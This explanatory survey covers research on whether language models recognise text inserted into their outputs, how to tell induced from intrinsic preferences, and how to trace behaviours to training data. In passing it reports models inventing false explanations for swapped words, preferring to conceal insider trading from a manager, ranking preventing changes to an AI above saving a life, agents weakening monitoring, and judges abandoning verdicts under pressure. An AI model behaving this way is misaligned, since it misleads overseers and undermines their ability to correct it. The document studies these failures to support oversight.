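G. and Lindsey asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone had prefilled its answer. They began its reply with "Haggis is". Across five such topics, the model put the probability that someone had prefilled its answer at 56% to 99%.

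A post-trained model has often chosen a topic before it writes its first word, and its stored activations for the user's message encode that choice. The researchers replaced those activations with ones from a message that asked specifically about haggis, so that the choice matched the words inserted into the reply. The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The opposite change could make the model report a prefill that had never happened, and this worked at some point in the reply on all eight topics they tried.

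The change worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just before the model gave its verdict. This suggests that the model compares its plan with the text only when it has to report. They then split the change into the part along the model's patterns for entropy and surprise, and the rest. The first part had no effect on the verdict, while the rest had the full effect. So a model can react to a passage as foreign and still say that it wrote it when asked.

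Anyone with access to the token probabilities could measure the reaction directly. But these experiments used short, simple prompts. Nobody knows yet how well the signal works in an agent session, where the model's own text alternates with error logs and web pages.

### One word swapped during writing

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed models' text while they were writing it. Nineteen open-weight models each answered 100 factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Testing 101 different substitutes on each question gave 10,100 trials per model.

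In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an untouched answer. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. The models wrote that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of all replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its own. The size of the rise in surprisal didn't predict what a model wrote about the swap. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the odd word in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of only 0.18 nats and remarked on it in 46%.

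Models that remarked on the inserted word usually made up an innocent explanation for it. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had added "scarf" to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "rowboat" by mistake, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. In a record of origin, the first two explanations would be false declared labels, because they attribute to the model a word that the software chose.

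The rise in surprisal is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it may seem, because the models might react the same way to a strange word of their own. Cetoli also never asked them about tampering, and the software kept swapping words while they tried to explain themselves. A model's own slip and a swapped word look the same in the text, so "my mistake" is a reasonable guess, but the model presents it as a fact.

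### A planted intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a model checks what it had been about to write when asked if it meant to say something. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the word an accident.

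Lindsey then planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activations. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When Lindsey added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, the model became much more likely to accept "bread" as intentional. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

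Two controls used the same 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone doesn't make the model accept the word. Planting the right concept after the inserted word didn't work either. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on what it was computing before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models in the study, but Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails.

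This agrees with the haggis experiment, although the two used different models and changed different things. A model's answer about authorship can depend on real traces of what it was going to write, so it can be more than a guess based on style. But the traces show what the model was inclined to write, and an inserted sentence may happen to match that. In the study of preferences, three of the four models that could detect insertions flagged them less often when the text argued for the option the model already preferred. If the shop's agent was already leaning towards 90 seconds, it would be more likely to accept an inserted 90 as its own.

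### Wording, reasoning and finished code

A small change of wording can reverse a model's answer. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced ten open-weight models to begin a harmful answer and then questioned them. When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models claimed they had 25.3% of the time on average. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three Qwen3 models said no almost every time, whether or not anyone had. Training improved the models' answers to the first question, but the improvement did not carry over to the second.

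Models that disowned a forced answer mostly cited safety rules. They may therefore have judged whether they should have written it, without any evidence of whether they did. That judgment would be little help in finding out whether a model wrote a harmless sentence about time limits.

Models are also poor at noticing changes to their reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that four open-weight models detected changes no better than chance without a warning to look for them, and usually only slightly better with one. The models did about as well on another model's reasoning as on their own, so they were probably looking for oddities in general. When they knew that someone had removed or reworded one step, they found the right place less than 10% of the time.

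A software team may most need to know whether an agent can recognise its own code weeks later. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models short Python programs and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 cases, although a third of the programs were its own. A team that relied on its answers would not record any code as written by GPT-5.

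When the models had to choose between two programs, most tended to claim the longer and better documented one. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, type notes and local names, most of the results fell to chance, but a simple trained classifier could still pick out GPT-5's programs in 93% to 96% of pairs. The code contained enough evidence to identify the author, but the models couldn't use it when asked. For old code without a record, the shop would do better to train such a classifier and mark its labels as inferred.

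St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found a similar bias in other kinds of text, with models tending to claim the text they judged to be better. Models were close to chance at recognising their own writing when the researchers showed them a single text as their own earlier turn, which is the shop's situation.

A model may also deny writing text that it did write. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B write short summaries of news articles and later asked it who had written them. It claimed its ordinary summaries with a probability of about 85% to 88%, but it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version, from before post-training. For summaries it had written while playing a pirate, the probability was 5%. An agent whose instructions change might similarly deny work it did under the earlier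 ones.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone has altered 100 of the 1,000 turns in an agent's history. The agent flags 35% of the altered turns and no genuine ones, which matches Opus 4.5's best result under the standard question. It claims to have written the other 965 turns, but 65 of those were altered. Its claim to have written a turn therefore lowers the chance that the turn was altered only from 10% to 6.7%.

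In general, if a share a of the turns is altered, and the agent flags a share d of the altered turns and a share f of the genuine ones:

share altered among claimed turns = a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + (1 − a)(1 − f))

share altered among flagged turns = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

The table applies this to 1,000 turns, of which 100 are altered. The 1% false-alarm rate is invented.

| Altered turns flagged | Genuine turns flagged | Altered among flagged turns | Altered among claimed turns |
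|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 9 of 9 (100%) | 91 of 991 (9.2%) |
| 35% | 0% | 35 of 35 (100%) | 65 of 965 (6.7%) |
| 35% | 1% | 35 of 44 (80%) | 65 of 956 (6.8%) |
| 95% | 1% | 95 of 104 (91%) | 5 of 896 (0.6%) |

A flag is much stronger evidence than a claim, as long as false alarms are rare. The chance that a flagged turn was altered also depends on how common alterations are. In ordinary work, perhaps only one turn in 1,000 is altered. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent would wrongly flag about ten genuine turns in every 1,000, and a flagged turn would have only about a 3% chance of being altered. Asking the same model five times would add little, just as several tests by one author add little to the first.

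### Using the answer in a record

The best evidence about the doubtful message is the log of model calls. If the software stored every response outside the agent's reach, a maintainer can search the log for the sentence and see whether the model produced it. The agent's answer matters only if responses are missing or someone doubts them. Even then, it should be recorded in a separate field as a declared label. The table shows an entry for a case where some responses are missing.

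| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Message 14 of the resumed session, with its fingerprint |
| Stored model responses | Missing for this part of the session |
| Agent's answer | "Not me" |
| How the maintainers asked | Standard question, in a copy of the session, with the model's version and the time |
| Author | Unknown |
| Next step | Compare with backups; treat the approval as missing until a maintainer confirms it |

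If the agent denies writing a message, that is a good reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse anyone of tampering. It makes sense to stop the agent from relying on the message in the meantime. An agent's claim that it did write the message shouldn't be used to fill an empty author field or to end an investigation prompted by other evidence. Neither answer affects whether the limit was authorized, since the agent couldn't have approved it even if it had written the sentence.

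The maintainers should ask in a copy of the session because the question may change what the agent does next. They should keep the wording fixed and record it, since an answer to "did you mean to say that?" isn't comparable with an answer to "did anyone tamper with this?". If the agent adds an explanation, they can check details such as a missing space or an odd tag, but the rest may be invented.

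A team that wants to rely on such answers can measure both error rates for its own model. It would copy some old sessions, alter a random half of them, and ask the standard question about each. The alterations should include sentences from other sessions of the same model, and the genuine turns should include failed work. The team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, because a more capable model's answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Opus 4.6 was the best of the 14 models at spotting replaced turns, yet it denied writing most of its own successful programming work.

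## Telling a model's own tendencies from induced preferences

Suppose the stored responses prove that the shop's agent wrote "raise the limit to 90 seconds". The maintainers may still want to know why it preferred a longer limit. The model may favour longer limits whatever it reads, or the support manager's message may have caused the preference. If the message caused it, the maintainers can change how the agent treats such messages. A general tendency would show up again in other files and in other shops that use the same model.

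### What "its own" can mean

All of a model's preferences depend on weights set by training, so its "own" preferences can't be uncaused. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that training and the current input can fully explain any objective a model seems to pursue. Random sampling affects which answer comes out but doesn't supply an objective. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that an objective originated in the model. If a preference had to be uncaused to count as one's own, people would have none either, since theirs depend on genes and upbringing.

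Three weaker meanings are more useful, because people can test them:

- *Stable under rewording:* the model makes the same choice when someone rephrases the question or reorders the options.
- *Stable across settings and personas:* the model makes the same choice when it is doing a different job, or when a prompt gives it a different character.
- *Present before the influence:* the model already made this choice before the message, prompt or training run that someone suspects of causing it.

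The last meaning is always relative to a particular influence. A tendency towards long time limits may have existed before the manager's message but not before last month's training, so a record should name the influence it rules out.

These meanings can conflict. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as having better vibes or being more democratic. The models answered either plainly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly between two of these settings in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rephrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance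 alone.

Whether Llama's views on countries count as its own therefore depends on which kind of stability is required. The views stay the same when the prompt is reworded, but many of them change across settings. A developer who tested only paraphrases would have reported a fixed preference.

Training can induce a preference that becomes one of the model's own tendencies. If a developer trains a model to favour long time limits, and the model then favours them in every setting, it has a tendency that came from training.

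### Running the choice with and without the suggestion

The basic test is to repeat the same choice with and without the suspected influence. Suppose the agent can deal with failing payments by lengthening the time limit (option A) or by keeping the limit and retrying the payment (option B). The maintainers restore the session to just before the manager's message arrived, then run it 100 times with the message and 100 times without. The agent chooses A in 70% of the runs with the message and in 40% of the runs without it.

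The average effect of the message is 30 percentage points. The message also reversed the agent's usual choice, since B was more common without it.

With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 17 to 43 points. With 20 of each, it would be about 1 to 59 points, so the maintainers can learn very little from a handful of reruns.

The two sets of runs should differ only in the suggestion. If the agent's notes already repeat the message, deleting the message leaves its influence in place. Deleting it also removes the news that payments are failing, so a better comparison would use a message that reports the failures without proposing anything. The maintainers should also swap the order of the options in half of the runs, because some models favour options in certain positions.

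It also makes sense to test several wordings. Shkolnikov had two open-weight models play a trading agent that had used inside information, and measured how strongly they preferred to conceal this from a manager. Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealment was 33 points higher on average when the manager didn't already know, but the difference was 59 points for positively framed questions and 8 points for negatively framed ones.

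The test also works for influences other than a suggestion. Shkolnikov compared three prompts to find out where a strategy of concealment came from. The first gave the model only its role as a trading system. The second added an objective and circumstances that rewarded concealment. The third also told the model to present the trade as the result of public analysis, and it produced a stronger preference for concealment than the second, by 48 points on Gemma and 24 on Qwen 3.6 27B.

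In this experiment, the prompt was a major source of the tactic. The test can't identify the source of any concealment that occurs when the prompt gives only the role, because removing one influence leaves all the others in place. Pre-training is one possible source.

OpenAI plans to use the same principle in paired tests of the agents that weakened its monitoring, varying the type of obstacle.

### Whether one run needed the suggestion

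Suppose last night's run included the manager's message and the model chose A. The maintainers want to know whether it would have chosen B without the message. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the chance of this the *probability of necessity*, meaning the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both happened.

The average difference of 30 points doesn't determine this probability, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the message. The table sorts 100 imaginary runs by what they would choose in each situation. All three versions fit the measured rates of 70% and 40%.

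| Choice with the message | Choice without it | Fewest runs needed it | The two choices are unrelated | Most runs needed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| A | B | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| B | A | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| B | B | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| **Share of the 70 A-runs that needed the message** | | **43%** | **60%** | **86%** |

To derive the limits, let n be the number of runs that choose A both with and without the message. Since 70 runs choose A with the message, 70 − n choose it only with the message. Since 40 runs choose A without the message, 40 − n choose it only without the message.

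No group can be negative, so n is at most 40. The three groups also can't add up to more than 100 runs:

n + (70 − n) + (40 − n) ≤ 100, so n ≥ 10

The number of runs that needed the message, 70 − n, is therefore between 30 and 60. Dividing by the 70 runs that chose A gives 43% and 86%. In general, if a is the rate of A with the suggestion and b is the rate without it:

max(0, a − b) / a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

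This calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Whether a run gets the message has nothing to do with what it would choose. Assigning the message at random ensures this, but a log of past runs may not meet the condition. The manager may write mostly on bad nights, when the agent would have lengthened the limit anyway.
- The reruns match the original in everything else, including the model's version, its settings and the contents of its context window.
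- Each run has a definite answer to what it would have chosen otherwise.

If the message also never turns a run away from A, the third row of the table is empty and the probability is exactly 43%. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. The two rates can't confirm it, though it often sounds plausible. It might fail, for example, if an agent that distrusts requests from people without authority sometimes chooses B because the manager asked for A.

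Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a chemical caused one person's illness. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the risk with exposure to be more than double the risk without it, which puts the probability of necessity above 50%. The shop's ratio is 1.75, so the maintainers can't conclude that the message was probably needed. They could if the agent had chosen A in fewer than 35% of the runs without the message.

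For future runs, the maintainers may care more about how often the message would change a choice from B to A. The same two rates imply that it would do so in 50% to 100% of the runs that choose B without it.

More runs would measure the 70% and 40% more precisely but would not bring the limits closer together. *WorldKernel* (2026) shows this with two artificial cases. In both, the outcome occurs 70% of the time with the cause and 50% without it, yet the probability of necessity is 29% in one and 50% in the other. Given the full tables of rates, a Claude model answered 40% five times in a row. The correct answer was a range, and 40% is wrong for both cases.

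Knowing more about the situation can narrow the range. Suppose half of the failures happen during bank outages, when the agent chooses A in 100% of runs with the message and 70% without. In the other half, it chooses A in 40% with the message and 10% without. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But when the agent chooses A with the message during an outage, the probability that it needed the message to do so is exactly 30%. Outside an outage, that probability is at least 75%. Across all such runs, the range shrinks to between 43% and 50%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a more general way to tighten such limits using partial knowledge of causes.

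### What a random choice would otherwise have been

The assumption that each run has a definite alternative is doubtful for language models. Software uses a random number to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that if one treats this step as truly random, the original choice contains no information about what would have happened with another prompt. Finding out requires running the model again. In the shop, 60% of the runs without the message choose B, so the probability of necessity is 60%.

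Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al., whose methods Beckers criticises, instead keep the random numbers fixed and change the prompt. This favours alternative outputs close to the original. It can help compare models with fewer runs, but Beckers considers it a poor fit for explanations, where the aim is often to find a small change in the prompt that makes a large difference.

If the random numbers stay fixed, the answer can also depend on a trivial detail of the software. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and always lists A first. It picks A if the number is below 0.7 with the message, or below 0.4 without it. Then in 43% of the runs where it picks A with the message, it would not have picked A without it.

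Another program lists the likelier option first. With the message, it picks A for numbers below 0.7. Without the message, B comes first, so the program picks B below 0.6 and A above. Only numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 give A both times, so 86% of the runs that chose A with the message would not have chosen it without the message. Both programs choose A equally often, and the manager's influence should not depend on how a program sorts a list.

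This is a good reason to prefer Beckers's answer. But the 60% figure follows from a view about what randomness means, and no experiment measured it. A record should therefore give the two measured rates and the range, and include 60% only if it also states that assumption. The record can accurately say that the message raised the chance of A from 40% to 70%, but the test doesn't establish that the agent chose A because of the message.

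### Tendencies that many models share

Models have some fairly consistent leanings. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to work on the one it chose, so its choice had a consequence.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, even when the creative tasks required equally long answers, so a general preference for writing less would not explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

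In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had first let models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from Quora. The models also ranked the categories of questions similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The average effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise comparable one only about 14% of the time. This could matter to an overseer because an agent that can choose its own tasks may put off the ones that produce bad news.

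Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because developers' training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers have little reason to want a model that dislikes tedious work. But training could still have produced these preferences as an unintended side effect. The researchers had no versions of the models from before post-training, so they couldn't test when the preferences appeared.

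Several models also strongly favoured options in one position on the page. The researchers corrected their preference scores for this bias, but it still affected their measure of consistency, which counts how often a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. More capable models had fewer such cycles. When the researchers left out the models with the strongest position bias, this trend weakened for the questions and was no longer significant for a set of professional tasks.

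### How the setting changes a preference

These choices between tasks came from a fairly uniform test, and the models' behaviour varied more across different settings. When the models could write whatever they liked, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative. When they instead had free time with a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

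Trhlik and colleagues measured how the setting affected more serious choices. Their models compared 50 outcomes, including receiving money, preventing deaths, saving animals and avoiding their own shutdown. The broad order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

The strength of the preferences changed even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest estimated rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across the five settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and none in the other settings.

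Asking a question without any context is itself one test condition, so the answer can't be assumed to reveal a model's underlying preferences. All five models favoured richer countries more when asked this way than they did on average.

These shifts may not be changes in what the model favours. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what is likely to appear in such a post, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for predicting an agent's actions. The shop's maintainers should test the agent on its real job, since a preference measured by a questionnaire may be much weaker or stronger there.

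### A signal that follows both kinds of preference

A model's own preferences would be easier to tell from induced ones if its activations marked them as its own. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of what a model currently prefers. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task by how much the model favoured it, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 and 0.94.

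The probe partly worked for other personas too. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with its usual ones. The probe was trained only on the usual assistant, yet its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's preferences. This correlation is weak but positive, so the two personas probably share part of the mechanism.

In Gemma, the signal also influences choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they did the reverse, it chose that task about 1% of the time.

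However, the signal also follows preferences that a prompt has just created. When the prompt included "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for cheese tasks shifted along with the model's choices. In a stricter test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched this interest showed the largest change of the 50 tasks.

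The probe therefore measures what the model prefers at the moment, whatever the source. Gilg and colleagues looked for a core preference that stayed the same under every persona and found no clear sign of one. The probe may still be useful in the with-and-without test, because comparing its scores could be faster than running the agent hundreds of times.

The method has only partly worked so far. Changing the activations along the same kind of direction did not control Qwen's choices. The probe also failed to transfer between Qwen's usual assistant and a version that further training had made sadistic.

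### Trained traits under opposing instructions

Experimenters can create a tendency in a model and then test whether a prompt removes it. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to have one of two traits from the Myers-Briggs personality test. "Thinking" models favoured logic and consistency, while "Feeling" models favoured personal values and other people's concerns. The researchers then told each model to act on the opposite trait.

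In one task, Llama 3.2 3B chose between two machines, one of which it had less information about. In another, it chose between lotteries. The table shows how often it picked the less familiar machine or the riskier lottery.

| Version of the model | Less familiar machine | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Trained to be Feeling | 31.3% | 69.7% |
| Trained to be Feeling, told to be Thinking | 66.3% | 24.4% |

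With the machines, the instruction moved the trained model most of the way back to the original. The original model with the same instruction chose the less familiar machine 78.6% of the time, so training still made a 12.3-point difference. With the lotteries, the instruction pushed the trained model well past its starting point in the other direction.

The trained model stayed on the same side of the original in 73.9% of 138 such comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the traits persist, but their measure is generous because it counts the machine task as a full success even though the instruction removed about four fifths of the shift. Even if only random variation remained, about half of the comparisons would fall on the same side.

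The Feeling trait also shows that a model's "own" tendencies can mean different things. The trait often survives an opposing instruction, so it is fairly stable across prompts, but the original model did not have it to the same degree. An overseer who tested only the finished model could easily mistake it for a preference the model had always had. Tracing such a trait to particular training examples requires other methods.

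### Choice blindness in people

The people who judge a model's work may also give unreliable accounts of their own preferences. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly gave them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

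Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with a task that AI companies use to train models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one from each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
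|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a reply that correctly linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

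The 91% result is less drastic than it sounds. About a third of the explanations still matched the original choice, so those participants had retained something of their reasons. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, so they had little cause to suspect a trick. The experiment shows that an explanation someone writes afterwards is a poor check on which option they preferred. It doesn't show that 91% of training labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the choice and left it unchanged.

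Errors in such labels can be hard to notice later. Wu trained a small model to predict people's choices, and randomly reversing 10% of the training labels lowered its accuracy on correctly labeled test data by only 0.9 points.

The shop's maintainers could make the same mistake. If a bug in the review screen recorded that a maintainer preferred 90 seconds to 60, they might well defend 90 seconds a week later. The approval record already has a copy of what the maintainer saw, and it should also include the maintainer's click on an option.

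### Choice blindness in model judges

Wu then tested 15 language models as judges. Each model picked the better of two answers and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked it for choosing the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

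The mistake was easy to correct because the model's earlier reply was still in its context window. In a harder version, the earlier reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer. This significantly increased errors in four of the 15 models. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

Wu presents this as evidence that models detect the swap by matching text and have no real knowledge of their own choices. That may be true of those four models, but six others still detected it almost perfectly when they had only the letter, though they may have done so by rereading the two answers. Either way, a maintainer can make a judge's later answers more reliable by keeping its reasoning next to its verdict.

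Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this part of the test, the user correctly identified the model's choice but said, without giving reasons, that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. A programming error invalidated the results for the other two. Most of the models that corrected a false statement about their choice could therefore identify what they had chosen, but still abandoned it under pressure.

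A verdict that follows such a message is a clear case of an induced preference. The 15 models are older or smaller than the best current ones, so today's rates may differ. The maintainers can easily avoid this influence by asking for the verdict before they reveal their own view, and keeping that verdict even if the model later gives a different one.

### Explanations made after the choice

A model can also explain a choice it never had a reason for. Shkolnikov asked two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a hidden choice that differed from the others. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Sampling had produced each answer when the question was asked, although it appeared to be a memory.

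The models could stick to a secret choice when the conversation already contained it. If the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, they later gave that number about 99.9% of the probability. If sampling had picked an option and the choice was then in the conversation, they later favoured it about 99% of the time.

Their explanations followed the same pattern. After a random draw settled the choice, the models gave reasons for whichever option came up. If Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, they reported that reason. So an explanation can be accurate when the real reason is already in the text, but an invented one may sound just as convincing.

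A model may still have an intention before it writes. The haggis experiment found traces of a planned topic in a model's activations before its first word. A state shared by all runs can strongly favour one option, but it can't contain a separate decision for each run.

In the shop, the agent may be equally inclined towards 60 and 90 seconds, and sampling may produce 90. If a maintainer then asks why, the agent may reply that some banks respond slowly. If sampling had produced 60, it might have replied that customers dislike waiting. Both statements could be true and relevant without having caused the choice.

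The maintainers can test this by copying the session, replacing the 90 in the agent's earlier message with 60, and asking the same question. If the agent defends 60 just as readily, its explanation is not evidence of why it originally chose 90. They can also ask the agent for its reasons before it chooses, then rerun the choice with those reasons removed or reversed. If the agent picks 90 just as often, those reasons probably had little influence.

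## Tracing a tendency back to training

Rerunning a session without the manager's message shows what effect the message had, but not why a preference appears in every session. Suppose the maintainers fine-tuned an open-weight model last month on 2,000 examples of past work, and their agent has since favoured long time limits in every file it edits. The model did not do this before, so the fine-tuning presumably caused it. The maintainers plan to reuse the data, so they want to know which examples are responsible.

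### Retraining without the suspects

The most convincing test is to apply the with-and-without comparison to the training data. The maintainers take the model from before the fine-tuning, fine-tune it again without the suspected examples, and measure how often it chooses a long limit. They also train a version that keeps the suspected examples but leaves out an equally large random set of others, because training on less data could weaken the preference by itself. They should train each version a few times, since results vary by chance between runs.

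If one retraining run takes an hour, testing 2,000 examples one at a time takes 83 days. Testing them this way would still miss any lesson that two examples share, and testing every pair would take almost two million runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of retraining computationally infeasible for large language models.

Retraining a model without certain examples to see whether they caused a behaviour can be practical when there is very little data. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) analysed only 200 examples and looked for those that mainly affected something other than the intended behaviour. Retraining without them raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Usually, though, developers rely on training-data attribution, methods that estimate which examples caused a behaviour. At best, they retrain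 a few times to check the examples that seem most responsible.

### Estimating influence from gradients

For each training example, software computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired text. It also computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. It then moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

A step on training example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size and ∇L(z) is the gradient. The same step changes the loss on some other text b by about −η∇L(z) · ∇L(b). If b is an instance of the behaviour, such as a reply that raises a limit to 90 seconds, a positive product means that training on z made the behaviour more likely. TracIn, a method that Pruthi et al. published in 2020, adds up these products over several saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

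influence(z, b) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(b, θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t. The table shows the calculation for an invented model with two weights, two checkpoints and a step size of 0.1. The behaviour's gradient is (1, 3) at the first checkpoint and (1, 1) at the second.

| Training example | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Product | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | Product | Influence |
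|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | (20, −4) | 8 | (10, −9) | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −4 | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.5 |

For A, the first product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Example C worked against the behaviour. B has the highest score, mostly because its gradients are large, even though they point in quite a different direction from the behaviour's. Some methods therefore divide each product by the lengths of the two gradients. This gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. A's cosine similarity is 0.71 at both checkpoints, while B's is 0.12 and 0.05, so A now ranks above B.

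Real gradients have billions of entries, and Li and colleagues argue that one example's effect is spread too thinly over them to stand out. They mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary training data and tested how well several methods could find them. Between 4% and 34% of TracIn's ten highest-ranked examples were harmful, depending on the model. Li and colleagues' own method, which compares activations and their gradients, scored over 99%. The test probably overstates this method's accuracy, because the harmful examples resemble each other and the test prompts much more than the rest of the data.

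Different attribution methods also identify different training examples as the source of a tendency. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Rankings from methods based on gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with each other. A ranking therefore gives only candidates, and the maintainers would still have to retrain to find out whether it is right.

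### BehaviorTrace

Testing an attribution method requires a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted such a behaviour and built BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, software scores them, and the model learns to favour the kind that scored well.

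Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method was supposed to identify the responses that had earned the bonus.

Retraining confirmed that these responses mattered, though in an earlier, very similar setup where the bonus lasted for the whole run. In three runs, removing the rewarded responses lowered the rate of QZXBT on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses did not change it. In the first run, the rate was still about 65% after the removal because the ten initial examples had already taught the model the association.

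Several methods then ranked the training responses. One control used only gradient size, with no information about which behaviour to look for. The table shows what share of the top-ranked responses had earned the bonus.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
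| Expected by chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

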